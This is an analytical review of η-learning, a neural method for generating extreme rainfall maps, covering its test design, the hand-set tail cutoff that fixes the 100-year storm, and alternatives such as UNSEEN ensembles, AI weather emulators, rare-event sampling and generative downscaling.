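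The experiment adds to the main test because the η-learning network had never processed these coarse maps, and its peaks still had about the right frequencies. The network therefore can't simply have memorised which hundred days to make extreme. The evidence would be stronger if the new maps came from a different source, because the generative model had learned from the same 25 years and may have nearly copied some of those days.

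A generative model can also produce the coarse maps needed for the thousands of storms that Chang described to Chu. The user would still have to search the results for storms of the desired rarity.

### Testing on years the network has not seen

Most of these doubts come from using the same record for both training and scoring. η-learning used every day of the record in training, so no year was entirely new to it, and the scores include the 180 days in the training pairs.

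The researchers could easily run a fairer test by taking the reference distribution and the coarse maps from 1999 to 2011 and scoring the network on 2012 to 2023. At about four days a year, the later period should contain some 48 days above 150 mm, enough to compare the tail, the coverage and the number of real storms identified. The match would certainly be worse, because the frequency of extremes differs from one decade to the next. But the test would reflect the position of planners, who always have to prepare for future storms using past statistics.

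The coarse maps make the test easier in another way. Each one contains 128 exact values from the detailed map of the same day. A coarse climate model, by contrast, produces averages over large areas, has biases, and doesn't put its storms where the real ones occurred. Chang and Sapsis call it a crucial assumption that well-aligned pairs of coarse and detailed maps are available. Where they aren't, Chang and Sapsis suggest nudging, or continually pulling the coarse model towards the observed weather as it runs, so that its days correspond to real ones.

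Thinning makes the task harder in one respect, because it can miss a downpour that falls between the points. An average over a large cell would keep a trace of that rain, so a network trained on averages might rank the days better. This test does not show whether that advantage would outweigh the biases of a real climate model.

### How rare the storms are

The region's highest cell value passes 150 mm on about four days a year. Higher levels are reached on far fewer days. In the whole record, about 25 days reach the level that the region passes once a year on average, ten reach the level it passes every two and a half years, and only one reaches the record's maximum. The test therefore provides a good deal of evidence about storms that the region has several times a year, little about ten-year storms, and nothing dependable about 100-year storms.

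The same storms are much rarer for a single town. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 cells pass 150 mm on each of those four days and that every cell is equally likely to be among them. A given cell would then pass 150 mm about once in 32 years. With ten cells instead of 100, it would be once in 320 years. Some of the storms in the test could be once-in-a-lifetime events for the places they hit. But the penalty and the published scores for peaks cover the whole region, so they don't measure whether any particular place gets such storms at the right rate.

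The announcement suggests a broader result than the experiments support. Chu describes maps of future extreme rainfall "over the continental United States". The researchers downloaded data for that whole area, but they tested the method on only a sixth of it and on past weather. New York City, the announcement's main example, is about 700 km from the nearest corner of the test area. Applying the method there would require local training pairs, coarse maps and a reference distribution, as well as repeating the checks.

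Chu also mentions a once-in-a-century event with a maximum of 300 mm. The reference distribution in the main test draws on 25 years of data and stops below 258 mm, so the test has no target for such an event. Chu lists duration among the features the method can map, but in the rainfall test each map covers one day and the network processes every day separately, so the results can't show whether a storm lasts six hours or returns the next morning.

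## Generating rain heavier than the record from an assumed distribution

In the main rainfall test, the reference distribution came from the record and so contained no peak above the record's maximum. To generate heavier rain, a user has to supply frequencies for higher peaks. Chang and Sapsis tried this in another experiment, using an assumed distribution.

They first fitted a GEV to all 9,044 daily peaks by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. This gave a location of 25.077 mm and a scale of 21.928 mm. They then raised the scale by hand to 25.928 mm, which moves every quantile 18% further from the location, making large peaks more common. Finally, they cut the distribution off at 258 mm. The discarded part held 0.47% of the probability, so they divided the rest by 0.9953 to bring the total back to 1.

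The training pairs, network and training settings were the same as in the main test, but the penalty's cutoff τ was 0.95 instead of 0.989, so it covered more days. It compared 350 quantile levels in the top 5% of days, about 450 days of the record.

### The sign of the shape parameter

The experiment is hard to interpret without first settling a discrepancy in the published parameters. Chang and Sapsis give the quantiles of a GEV with location ζ, scale σ and shape κ as

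Q(q) = ζ + (σ/κ) · [(−ln q)^(−κ) − 1],

and report a shape of −0.179. In this formula a negative shape means that the curve has a ceiling, at ζ − σ/κ. With the raised scale, the ceiling would be 25.077 + 25.928/0.179, or about 170 mm. A curve that ends at 170 mm can't be cut off at 258 mm.

Maximum likelihood also couldn't produce this fit, because it can't select a curve that gives observed data a probability of zero. With the original scale, the curve would have a ceiling of about 148 mm, but roughly 100 days in the record have peaks above 150 mm.

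A shape of +0.179 removes the contradiction, because the formula then gives 258.2 mm at the level where 0.47% of the probability remains, which agrees with the reported cutoff. The discrepancy probably comes from a difference in sign convention. According to the documentation of SciPy, a scientific library for Python, several other sources and programs give the shape the opposite sign. In SciPy's *Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*, a shape of −0.179 describes the same curve as +0.179 in the paper's formula. Chang and Sapsis used SciPy to estimate densities, so they may well have used it for this fit and copied the sign unchanged. The error, if it is one, affects how a reader reconstructs the curve but probably did not affect the training.

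### How the cutoff sets the 100-year day

The table below is a new calculation from the published parameters, with a shape parameter of +0.179, and not a result of the experiment. It treats days as independent draws, so a 100-year day has a 1 in 36,525 chance of occurring. Only the two quantiles that Chang and Sapsis report come from the record. All values are in millimetres and refer to the wettest cell in the region.

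| Level | Record | Fitted curve | Raised scale, no cutoff | Raised scale, cut at 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 quantile | 122 | 111 | 127 | 123 |
| 0.989 quantile | 150 | 177 | 205 | 185 |
| One-year day | | 255 | 297 | 228 |
| 10-year day | | 434 | 509 | 254 |
| 100-year day | | 706 | 830 | 258 |

The cutoff reduces the 100-year day from about 830 mm to 257.8 mm, almost exactly the cutoff itself. Any cutoff well below 830 mm would have put the 100-year day close to the cutoff. At 400 mm, for example, the 100-year day would have been about 397 mm. With a cutoff that low, the size of the rarest storms depends mainly on the cutoff, which the researchers chose by hand, and hardly at all on the curve's location, scale and shape.

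The 258 mm cutoff is also surprisingly low. Without it, the curve would produce more than 258 mm on 0.47% of days, or 1.7 days a year, so the researchers discarded storms that would be fairly routine under their own curve. They had good reason to, because even before they raised the scale, the fitted curve predicted about 24 days above 258 mm in the record, and there were none.

The GEV fits the tail poorly because Chang and Sapsis fitted it to every day's peak, although it is meant for yearly or similar maxima. As a result, 95% of the data points that determined its shape came from outside the top 5%. A curve can fit those ordinary days well and still be far off for the rare ones. The raised curve also gives a negative peak on about 5.5% of days, but this does no harm here because the penalty ignores the low end of the distribution.

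Therefore, neither 830 mm nor 258 mm is a usable estimate of the region's 100-year daily rainfall. The record gauge reading of 527 mm at McEwen, Tennessee, lies between them.

The assumed distribution is more informative about storms that occur more often. It closely matches the record at the 0.95 quantile and diverges from it above that. Peaks above 150 mm occur on nine or ten days a year in the assumed distribution, compared with four in the record. The network therefore mostly had to learn to produce familiar heavy rain more often, and producing rain beyond the record was only a small part of its task. The 300 mm day in MIT's announcement is beyond this target distribution.

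### What the generated maps can show

Chang and Sapsis show the resulting maps for selected days beside the coarse maps, the true maps and those from the baseline network. They say that the results depend on the assumed tail and should not be read as physically validated predictions.

That caution is necessary because there is nothing to compare the maps with. If the true peak on some day was 150 mm and the network generates 185 mm, the difference isn't an error, since the user asked for a scenario with heavier rain. The true map also can't show whether the extra rain has a realistic shape.

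Each coarse map comes from a real day, whose winds and moisture produced a certain amount of rain. The assumed distribution requires more rain on the same day, which is also a physical problem because the network has no information about where the extra moisture would come from. A real storm that produced 250 mm might be larger, slower or of a different kind from the one that produced 150 mm, but the network can only build the 250 mm storm from the patterns in 180 training pairs.

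### What happens when the tail is wrong

To measure how much the choice of tail matters, the researchers trained five more networks on targets that differed only in their tails. They set each target by a number α:

Q_α(q) = Q_true(q) + α · [Q_GEV(q) − Q_true(q)].

Q_true is the record's quantile, and Q_GEV is the quantile of the cut GEV. An α of 0 gives the record's tail, and an α of 1 gives the assumed tail. A negative α makes the tail lighter than the record's, and an α of 2 puts it twice as far from the record's tail as the GEV's tail is.

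The second column below is again calculated from the published parameters. The last two come from Chang and Sapsis and cover all 9,044 days.

| α | Target at the 0.989 quantile (mm) | Root-mean-square error (mm) | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 115 | 2.926 | 0.947 |
| −0.5 | 133 | 2.968 | 0.947 |
| 0.5 | 167 | 3.194 | 0.945 |
| 1.5 | 202 | 3.424 | 0.941 |
| 2 | 219 | 3.527 | 0.941 |

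The error rises by about 21% from the lightest tail to the heaviest, while the similarity barely changes. Chang and Sapsis conclude that too heavy a tail mainly makes the rainfall amounts less accurate and leaves the spatial structure close to the truth. The claim about amounts is well supported, but the claim about structure relies on the similarity score, which hardly responded in the main test when a storm was in the wrong place.

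The error keeps falling as the target's tail becomes too light. If the error measured how well a network handles extremes, it should be lowest at α = 0, where the tail is right. A target that is too light by half the gap to the GEV gives an error of 2.968 mm, and one too heavy by the same amount gives 3.194 mm. The main test used the record's own frequencies, though with a different penalty cutoff, and its error of 3.112 mm falls between the two. The baseline network, which misses most of the extreme rain, has the lowest error, 2.878 mm.

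A user who tried several tails and kept the one with the smallest map error would therefore generate storms that are too weak. The user can't detect an underestimated tail from the map error, and underestimating the tail is the more dangerous mistake for a city. Checking the tail requires separate evidence about how often large peaks occur.

The row for α = −1 may also be less meaningful than the others. If the two published quantiles of the record are right, its target is 121 mm at the 0.95 quantile but only 115 mm at the 0.989 quantile. No distribution can have those values, because quantiles can't fall as the level rises. Either the figure of 122 mm for the record is inaccurate or the network was given an impossible target. The trend still holds in the other four rows.

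### Is the severity an input or a result?

Sapsis told Chu that the researchers were trying to quantify how bad a 100-year Katrina would be, but η-learning can't do this if "bad" means the highest rainfall, because the user has to supply that figure before training begins. Entering a 100-year peak of 258 mm produces storms of about 258 mm, and raising the peak to 397 mm would produce storms of about that amount if training succeeded. A 258 mm storm in the output is therefore no evidence that such a storm is possible, or that it would come once in 100 years.

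Chang and Sapsis accept much of this. They list the method's reliance on an accurate reference distribution as a limitation and write that an error in the supplied tail can pass directly into the generated storms. They defend η-learning as useful because it turns a distribution of peaks into maps with wet areas, edges and several storms on the same day. A planner can run these maps through a model of a drainage network, which isn't possible with a list of peak values. An engineer who estimates a 100-year rainfall for a gauge also has to assume the form of the tail.

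This defence is reasonable, but if the peaks are an input, the method's value depends on how realistic the size, shape and position of its storms are. The main test gave mixed evidence on these features, and the experiment with the assumed GEV does not check them. A useful check would be to hide the heaviest storms of a long simulation, supply the correct tail, and compare the areas of the generated storms with those of the hidden ones.

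The researchers also propose replacing the single reference distribution with a set of plausible ones. Training could then target the worst case in the set or weight each distribution by its credibility. They haven't tested either approach, and the two would give quite different results. Suppose two candidate distributions put some quantile at 172 mm and 231 mm. A network that minimises the larger of its two gaps will produce 201.5 mm, halfway between them. A network that minimises a weighted sum of the gaps will produce the value from whichever candidate has more weight. With weights of 60% on 172 mm and 40% on 231 mm, it would produce 172 mm, and the heavier tail would have no effect on the result.

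Training one network for each plausible tail and keeping the results separate would probably be better for a planner. The planner could then see, for example, that a drain copes with storms from four of the tails but fails under the fifth, which a compromise between the tails would hide. The sensitivity test shows that training five networks is practical, but not which tails to include. That choice depends on how much can be learned from the available records.

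### How well a short record fixes the 100-year storm

Hydrologists often estimate a tail from only the values above a high threshold, so that ordinary days don't influence it. The standard family for the amounts above the threshold is the generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale s and the same shape parameter as the GEV. If peaks pass a threshold u on r days a year, the T-year day is

u + (s/κ) · [(rT)^κ − 1].

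The main test's record has about 100 days above 150 mm, or four a year. Suppose, for illustration, that a fit to those days gave a scale of 15 mm and a shape of 0.1. The 100-year day would then be

150 + (15/0.1) · (400^0.1 − 1) ≈ 273 mm.

With 100 independent days, the usual large-sample formula gives the shape a standard error of (1 + κ)/√100, or 0.11. Shapes of 0 and 0.2 are therefore both within one standard error of the estimate. Allowing for uncertainty in both the scale and the shape, the standard error of the 100-year day is about 35 mm, and its 95% range is roughly 205 to 340 mm. If the 100 days came from only 50 separate storms, the standard error would be about 50 mm.

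This range reflects only chance variation in which storms fell during those 25 years. It assumes that the generalized Pareto curve still holds far beyond the data and that the reanalysis represents heavy rain accurately. A plausible set of tails for η-learning should be at least this wide, and 258 mm would be near the middle of it.

The standard error shrinks with the square root of the record's length, so halving the error takes four times as many years of data. Liu, Simpson and Brierley (2026) call estimating the intensity and frequency of extreme rain a fundamental challenge, particularly where records are limited. Spatial models can help by using data from nearby places to estimate the tail at each one. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Predicting extreme rainfall through novel spatial modeling* (2026) describes how researchers in Japan combined GEV curves with spatial modelling of weather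 data from 1981 to 2020. But neighbouring places often get their heaviest rain from the same storm, so 40 years of data from each of 20 gauges contain much less information than 800 years from one gauge.

Climate models and AI weather models can supply more years of weather than the observed record. Berkeley Lab's *Using Machine Learning-based Weather Model Emulators to Quantify Weather Extremes* (2026) maps 1-in-1,000-year and even 1-in-100,000-year rainfall, along with the shape parameter and the standard error of each estimate. The statisticians Paciorek and Cooley made the maps from large sets of weather simulated by a machine-learning model. With enough simulated years, the sampling error can become very small, but the standard error then measures uncertainty about the model's tail, which may differ from the real one.

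*Solving the lack of data issue for machine learning for rare climate events* (Lancelin, Bouchet and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a Bayesian approach that combines climate-model output with the historical record to estimate the probability of extremely rare events. Such an estimate would suit η-learning well because it yields a range of plausible tails with a probability for each, and a user could train a network on several of them.

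### A tail that moves with the climate

Even a perfect estimate of the tail from 1999 to 2023 would describe only the climate of those years. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree Celsius of warming, so heavy rain generally becomes heavier as the climate warms. Modest increases in the amount of rain can greatly change how often a given amount falls.

In the invented town, rainfall on the wettest day of the year follows a distribution with a location of 80 mm, a scale of 20 mm and a shape of zero. The town's 100-year storm brings 172 mm. If every yearly maximum were 7% larger, the 100-year storm would bring 184 mm, and a storm of at least 172 mm would come about once in 57 years.

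The increase may not be uniform. De Vries, Castruccio and colleagues (2026), in *Rareness Amplified INtensification of Extreme rainfall (RAINE)*, describe a pattern in which the rarest rainfall intensifies fastest. In the invented town, the location might rise by 7% but the scale by 20%. The wettest day of a typical year would then have about 8% more rain, and the 100-year storm about 14% more. A storm of 172 mm would occur about once every 37 years. Applying the change measured in ordinary heavy rain to the whole distribution would underestimate the change in the worst storms.

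Statisticians can include warming by letting the GEV's parameters depend on global temperature, for example with a location of ζ₀ + ζ₁T, where T is the amount of warming. Each added term is another parameter to estimate from the same few decades of data, and a trend in the shape parameter is the hardest to detect. A short record therefore leaves both the present tail and its direction of change uncertain.

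η-learning makes no allowance for a changing climate by itself. Chang and Sapsis name a shift in the tail as one way in which the reference distribution can be wrong. A user could supply a distribution for a warmer climate and retrain, but the coarse maps from 1999 to 2023 would still provide the weather. The network would put heavier rain on the days it already ranks as wettest, in the seasons when they occurred. If warming also moves storms to other months or changes their paths, the user would need coarse maps from simulations of the future climate, and training pairs that show how coarse and detailed rain are related in it.

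## Other ways to generate storms that have never been recorded

Every method for generating unrecorded storms needs information about how heavy they could be and how often they should occur. In η-learning, this information comes from the reference distribution. Most alternatives rely on the equations of physics or on a network that has learned how weather develops all over the world. Several also generate winds, temperatures or hourly rain, which give planners more ways to judge whether a storm is possible.

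### Searching many simulations of the same climate

If researchers run a physical weather model many times from slightly different starting points, the runs drift apart, and each simulates weather that could have happened but did not. Forecasting centres keep archives of such runs. These archives contain far more weather than the observed record, so researchers can search them for events worse than any observed.

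In *A framework for generating catalogues of high-impact UNSEEN flood events*, Bianco, Davini and colleagues (2026) credit Osinski and colleagues with pioneering this approach in 2016. Its usual name, UNSEEN ("UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles"), comes from *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate* (Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues, 2017).

Thompson and colleagues asked whether anyone could have anticipated the rainfall of January 2014, when south-east England had 30% more rain than in any previous January for over a century. They used simulations from the UK Met Office's climate prediction system, with 40 runs starting each November and 40 each May over 35 years. These runs contained 22,400 October-to-March months, compared with 210 in the observations.

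Before looking for extremes, the researchers checked that the model's rain was realistic. They drew thousands of random series from the simulations, each as long as the observed record, and calculated the average, the spread and two measures of the distribution's shape for each series. The test required the observed values to all lie within the central 95% of the simulated ones, and the model passed for south-east England. The test is reasonable but not very strict about the tail, because extremes vary so much between 35-year samples that a model with a moderately wrong tail could also pass.

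In the simulations, a given winter had a 7% chance of including at least one month that broke the observed record for that calendar month. In an unchanging climate, next January has a 1 in 36 chance of beating the previous 35, and the chance of at least one new record in six independent months is about 16%. The simulated chance was probably lower because some of the observed records, including January 2014's, were unusually high.

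The simulations are more informative about rainfall amounts. Estimates of the 1-in-100-year monthly total based on only 35 simulated years ran as high as 234 mm. The full set gave 205 to 210 mm, close to the 205 mm that fell in January 2014, and only two simulated months exceeded 234 mm.

Each simulated month also includes the weather that caused the rain. In some of the extreme Januaries, storms repeatedly crossed the Atlantic, as they did in 2014. In others, moist subtropical air moved north under a pressure pattern that isn't normally associated with wet British winters. η-learning can't reveal new causes of extreme rain in this way, because it raises the rain on days that the network already ranks as wet.

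The approach can also show extremes in unexpected seasons. In *How unlikely was the storm Hans?*, Hellan, Dunn-Sigouin and colleagues (2026) studied a storm that flooded eastern Norway in August 2023. They reused three and a half years of ECMWF's extended-range forecasts and the forecasts it had rerun for the previous 20 years. Hans was at the high end of the simulations. The heaviest rain was most likely between July and September, but two of the most extreme simulated storms came in May, when melting snow already fills the rivers. Planners in Norway could therefore prepare for extreme rain during snowmelt, a combination that Hans did not bring.

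Bianco and colleagues pooled past seasonal forecasts of river flow for the Panaro, a river in northern Italy. They used a flood damage model to select the worst events by damage instead of rainfall, then reconstructed the weather patterns behind them.

The main weakness of UNSEEN is that its estimates of the most extreme events depend on the quality of the physical model. Thompson and colleagues warn that relying on one model may make their estimates overconfident. Their model had grid points about 60 km apart, which is adequate for simulating a wet month over a region but far too coarse for a cloudburst over a town. The 2025 review *How to stop being surprised by unprecedented weather* gives the reason for accepting these limits, which is that physical simulations keep variables consistent with one another across space and time, while statistical generators depend more on patterns in past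 data.

### Running an AI weather model for thousands of winters

The 22,400 simulated months contain few events with a yearly chance below about 0.1%, so Thompson and colleagues could not estimate the probability of rarer events by counting them. Designers of dams and nuclear power stations may need to know how much rain a 1-in-10,000-year event would bring. Physical simulations long enough to estimate this require a great deal of computing, so researchers have started to use AI weather models instead.

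*Evaluation of AI-based seasonal weather ensembles as input for fluvial flood risk* (Ashcroft, Poulston and colleagues, 2026) describes PrecipHENS, a system developed by researchers at the flood-risk company JBA Risk Management and the chip maker Nvidia. The system combines two AI models trained on ERA5. The first forecasts the global atmosphere six hours ahead and repeats this step until the end of the winter. The second estimates rainfall from 20 of the forecast variables.

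The researchers generated different winters by making nine slightly different versions of the state of the atmosphere on each of eight days in November 2023. They ran every version through 14 copies of the forecasting model, trained on the same data from different random starting values. This produced 8 × 9 × 14 = 1,008 winters on a grid of 0.25°, or about 28 km from north to south. The analysis began in December, by which time the runs depended little on the November weather. Each pair of winters took a little over 13 minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), so all 1,008 took about 112 GPU hours.

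The researchers tested PrecipHENS on the Elbe basin in central Europe against a statistical model that flood-risk companies commonly use. The statistical model starts by resampling past seasons. For each extreme storm, it changes where the storm begins, draws a new severity, and fills in the rain elsewhere from the statistical relationships between places in the historical storm. It then converts the results to millimetres with an extreme-value curve fitted for each location. Its information about the tail therefore comes from fitted curves, as it can in η-learning, though η-learning uses one curve for the whole region.

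To compare the variety of storms, Ashcroft and colleagues used principal component analysis, which describes each map by how strongly it shows a few common patterns. They plotted the extreme days using the two most important patterns, which accounted for 67.8% of the variation in the historical extremes, and divided the plot into equal squares. PrecipHENS had at least one day in 80.9% of the squares, the statistical model in 50.1% and the historical record in 18.8%.

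The comparison with history is uneven because the record has only 44 years, and a larger sample reaches more squares. The comparison with the statistical model is fairer because that model generated 1,000 winters. Even so, a high score shows only that the storms are varied. A program that generated impossible storms could cover the whole plot, and Ashcroft and colleagues caution that the score does not measure physical plausibility.

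Their comparison of rare rainfall amounts is more useful to a planner. The statistical model gave higher return levels than the historical record, and the excess was larger for rarer events, probably because the model kept reusing a few exceptional past storms. PrecipHENS agreed well with the record for return periods of 2 to 10 years. For 20 to 100 years, its values scattered around the historical ones and tended to be too high where extremes are lighter and too low where they are heavier.

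This is encouraging, but the comparison can hide errors. The researchers produced the "historical" rain by applying their second AI model to ERA5's atmospheric data, rather than using measured rain, so any error in that model affects both sides of the comparison and largely cancels out. They also fitted every dataset with a Gumbel distribution, which is a GEV with the shape parameter fixed at zero. That avoids unstable fits to 44 years of data, but it can't reveal whether PrecipHENS's distribution has the wrong shape. With 1,008 simulated winters, they could have read the 100-year value almost directly from the simulations, since about ten winters should exceed it.

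Ashcroft and colleagues then ran the simulated weather through a model of river flow in 1,362 catchments. They paired each winter with 43 states of the ground and rivers on 1 December, which gave 43,344 seasons of flow. Average flows were slightly too low, but the highest flows in the larger catchments closely matched those from historical weather. η-learning has not been tested this way, and its rainfall maps alone would not be enough, because the river model also needs temperature to calculate evaporation and snowmelt.

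### Can the AI model's tail be trusted?

PrecipHENS has no explicit reference distribution. Its most extreme rainfall comes from what the AI model learned about how the atmosphere develops, and AI forecasting models have trouble producing weather stronger than the strongest comparable events in their training data. A very long simulation could therefore generate thousands of storms that all stay below a limit that doesn't exist in the real atmosphere.

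*Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (Paciorek and Cooley, 2025) used a different AI model, ACE2, to simulate 10,560 years of weather over the United States on a 1° grid. With enough simulated years, the highest daily rainfall exceeded the maximum in the 83-year ERA5 record across much of the country. ACE2 therefore isn't capped at each place's own record. But the simulation is 127 times as long as the record, so even a model that makes extreme rainfall much too rare should break many local records in that time.

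The shape of the simulated tail is harder to interpret. Paciorek and Cooley estimated a negative shape parameter in 56% of the grid cells, which implies an upper limit on daily rainfall. Earlier studies of rainfall have generally found positive values. Paciorek and Cooley suggest that those estimates may be misleading because short records made it necessary to include rain that was not very extreme. In their own data, the estimated shape parameter fell as they restricted the fit to heavier rain. But a false limit on rainfall in ACE2 would also produce negative values, and simulating more years with the same model could not show which explanation is correct.

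Their results do show a risk in using a fitted curve to make a reference distribution. They compared fitted curves with the 1,000-year and 10,000-year values read directly from the simulation. A GEV fitted to yearly maxima, the usual choice, greatly overestimated the rainfall in places with the heaviest extremes. A curve fitted to only the 499 wettest days in each cell came close to the simulation's values, but no observed record is long enough to provide 499 days that rare.

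Researchers can't directly check an AI model's 1,000-year storms against a record of a few decades, as Lancelin and colleagues point out in their 2026 conference abstract on the shortage of data. Instead, they can simulate a very long climate with a simple physical model, train an AI model on a short part of it, and compare the AI model's extremes with those in the rest of the simulation. The abstract describes such an experiment with 100,000 simulated years, 100 of them used for training. The experiment includes severe tropical rain as well as heat waves, but the abstract does not report the results.

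Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with heat waves in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*. They trained an AI model on 100 simulated years from PlaSim, a fairly simple global climate model, and ran the AI model 50,000 times. The AI model's summer temperatures had the wrong average and spread, so it gave incorrect return periods even for heat waves that occur about once a decade. The test used only one AI model and did not cover rain, so PrecipHENS may do better.

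### Letting an AI model choose which simulations to continue

Lancelin and colleagues found that the same AI model was also useful for guiding PlaSim towards extreme weather, while PlaSim's equations produced the weather itself. Their method, a form of rare-event sampling, saves computing time by stopping simulations that are unlikely to become extreme and copying the promising ones.

To study week-long heat waves over France and the US Midwest, they proceeded as follows:

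1. Start 400 runs of PlaSim on 2 July from slightly different conditions.
2. Pause the runs every five days. From the current state of each one, use the AI model to make 100 quick forecasts of the week that begins on 1 August. The average forecast temperature for the region is the run's score.
3. Copy runs with high scores and drop runs with low scores, keeping the total at 400. Change each copy slightly so that it develops differently from the original.
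4. Continue to the end of the target week and count the runs that exceed a chosen temperature, giving less weight to those that come from repeated copying.

The researchers switched off the selection at the first three pauses so that the runs had time to diverge.

The weighting is what turns a deliberately biased set of runs into a probability. In the first active selection, a run with rescaled score θ gets on average

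exp(Cθ) / (average of exp(Cθ) over all runs)

copies, where C sets how strict the selection is. Later selections use the change in Cθ since the previous one, so a run isn't rewarded twice for the same forecast. If N is the number of runs, and mᵢ is the product of these average copy numbers along the history of run i, the chance of the extreme event is approximately

P ≈ (1/N) · Σ 1/mᵢ,

where the sum covers only the runs in which the event happens.

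Suppose two of the 400 final runs reach the extreme temperature, and the selection multiplied their ancestors by four on three occasions. Then mᵢ is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for both runs, and the estimated probability is 2/(400 × 64), or 1 in 12,800. Counting two runs out of 400 without correcting for selection would give 1 in 200. Without selection, 400 runs would probably contain no such heat wave.

To check the method, Lancelin and colleagues ran PlaSim 50,000 times without selection. The 400 guided runs gave accurate return periods up to 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary runs were accurate only up to about 50 years. The older version of rare-event sampling, which scores each run by its current temperature, stopped finding hotter events beyond a return period of about 100 years, because the temperature in mid-July is a poor predictor of heat in the first week of August.

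For a 10,000-year heat wave, the guided runs generally reduced the computing needed by a factor of more than 100. In one measure for France, the factor peaked at 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events. Physics World's *AI-enhanced rare-event sampling helps predict extreme weather* gives a factor of up to 1,000. That matches the ratio between the return periods of 50,000 and 50 years but is well above the reductions the researchers measured.

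This arrangement keeps the AI model's errors from entering the weather directly. If its forecasts are poor, the researchers waste runs on unpromising weather and get a noisier estimate, but the weights still correct for the selection if there are enough runs. With only a few hundred runs, a very poor score can miss the extremes altogether, as the older version did.

There is less evidence for rainfall. Lancelin and colleagues list rain among the possible applications and cite a 2023 study by Wouters, Schiemann and Shaffrey that used rare-event sampling to simulate extremely wet European winters. A wet season builds up over months, so rain that has already fallen helps to identify the runs likely to become extreme. A violent storm over one city develops with much less warning. The AI model would have to recognise days in advance which runs were heading towards such a storm, so the saving in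 computation could be far smaller than for heat.

The guided runs also have every fault of the physical model. PlaSim is coarse, and the test assumed an unchanging climate. According to the University of Chicago, where several of the researchers work, the next step is to connect the algorithm to a state-of-the-art weather or climate model. Checking the results with 50,000 ordinary runs of such a model would take too much computing to be feasible.

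### Adding fine detail to coarse weather

None of these methods shows how rainfall varies from town to town, let alone from street to street. Generative downscaling can add that detail. Like η-learning, it turns coarse maps into detailed ones, but it learns what heavy rain looks like from a large set of detailed maps that already includes many intense storms.

Glawion, Polz and colleagues (2024), in *Global spatio-temporal downscaling of ERA5 precipitation through generative AI*, trained a system named spateGAN-ERA5 on German weather-radar data from 2009 to 2020. One of its two competing networks generates detailed rain maps from the coarse ERA5 data, and the other learns to distinguish them from real radar maps. Blurred rain is easy to recognise as false, so the first network learns to generate sharp storms.

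In this application, ERA5 has hourly values about 24 km apart. The system's output has values every 2 km and every 10 minutes, so each coarse value becomes 12 × 12 × 6 = 864 detailed ones. If a coarse cell averages 10 mm of rain in an hour, but all of it falls on a tenth of the area, that tenth gets 100 mm. The system can therefore generate local rain far heavier than anything in the coarse data without increasing the average. Once trained, it generates eight hours of rain over an area 336 km across in 0.04 seconds on one GPU.

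The researchers tested the system on radar data from Germany, the United States and Australia for 2021. For rain above 5 mm an hour, it was the only method compared that placed the rain with acceptable accuracy. Simple interpolation of ERA5 had smaller point-by-point errors because smooth maps avoid the double penalty. η-learning also had a larger squared error than its baseline. Unlike η-learning, however, Glawion and colleagues' system was tested by comparing whole sequences of generated rain with independent radar measurements from a year outside the training data and from two other countries.

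spateGAN-ERA5 is designed to keep average rainfall in line with ERA5, so it generated strong rain too rarely in the United States and Australia and too often in Germany. KIT, the German institute where the researchers developed it, recommends it for regions with few weather observations. It would add useful detail there, but ERA5 is itself based on fewer observations in such regions, and spateGAN-ERA5 can't correct a storm that ERA5 has missed or made too weak.

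The system's information about extremes comes from the radar data, which provide the small-scale peaks, and ERA5, which provides the weather around them. When applied to ERA5 alone, the system generates new versions of days that happened. To get an unrecorded regional storm, a user would have to apply it to simulated weather, which may have different errors from ERA5.

Logan, Cotterill and colleagues (2026), at the Met Office and the University of Bristol, plan to do this with another system in *Attribution of convective rainfall events using AI-downscaling*. They start with a large set of physical climate simulations for England and Wales, some of them for a climate without human influence. They then add detail with CPMGEM, a diffusion model trained on climate simulations fine enough to represent individual thunderstorms. CPMGEM can generate several detailed maps from each coarse one, so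 the final dataset will be larger than the original.

Their abstract is subtitled "how extreme can we go?" but does not yet include an answer. The researchers first have to check whether CPMGEM works on simulations from a different version of the climate model, preserves the effect of warming, and generates realistic extremes. These checks matter because a network can generate a realistic-looking storm for weather unlike any in its training data and still get the amount of rain wrong. If CPMGEM passes, both the large-scale weather and the local detail in its storms will have a physical source, and nobody will have to choose the highest rainfall in advance.

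### Continuing a storm from its first hours

In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (October 2026), Tsao, Chaney and colleagues at Duke University describe StormGen, a generator that produces the whole life of a storm. They trained it on 268 storms in south-east Texas. The user supplies the first six hours of a real storm and describes what should follow, including its duration, amount of rain and highest intensity. A diffusion model then generates all the remaining hours together on a 3 km grid.

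The researchers also ran the kind of test that η-learning still needs. They removed the 96 most extreme storm periods from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey (2017), and had StormGen continue each one from its beginning. The prompt specified an extreme storm but gave no other details of the real one. For a typical removed storm, about a third of the 32 generated versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its duration and its peak intensity. This share did not fall systematically for the most severe storms.

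Among the rainfall generators, this is the strongest evidence that a network can go beyond the storms it learned from. The test is easier than the planner's problem in one respect, because the first hours of a real extreme storm contain clues about the rest of it. In *Record-breaking rainfall*, Chen, Mahto and colleagues designed a related test for a statistical generator of hourly rain. Using data from 2,703 rain stations, they fitted the generator without the year of the record rainfall and checked whether it could still reproduce that record.

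StormGen also generated too much rain. It produced 64 continuations from a single hour of Harvey's rain. In two Houston watersheds, their median rainfall over the next 24 hours was 268 mm, compared with 168 mm in the reference data, and one in ten exceeded about 460 mm. Tsao and colleagues acknowledge that the system tends to make storms too long and too wet, and they advise against using it to estimate return levels until someone corrects this.

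Storm transposition, an established alternative, moves real storms from elsewhere in the region to the place of interest. Tsao and colleagues looked for close matches to the most severe 2% of observed storms. They found matches for 45% of these storms in StormGen's collection, 33% in an equally large collection of observed storms and 3% in the collection made by transposition. The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap, so StormGen did about as well as real data. However, StormGen's user chooses how severe the storms should be, so the result does not show that it would generate severe storms at the right rate by itself.

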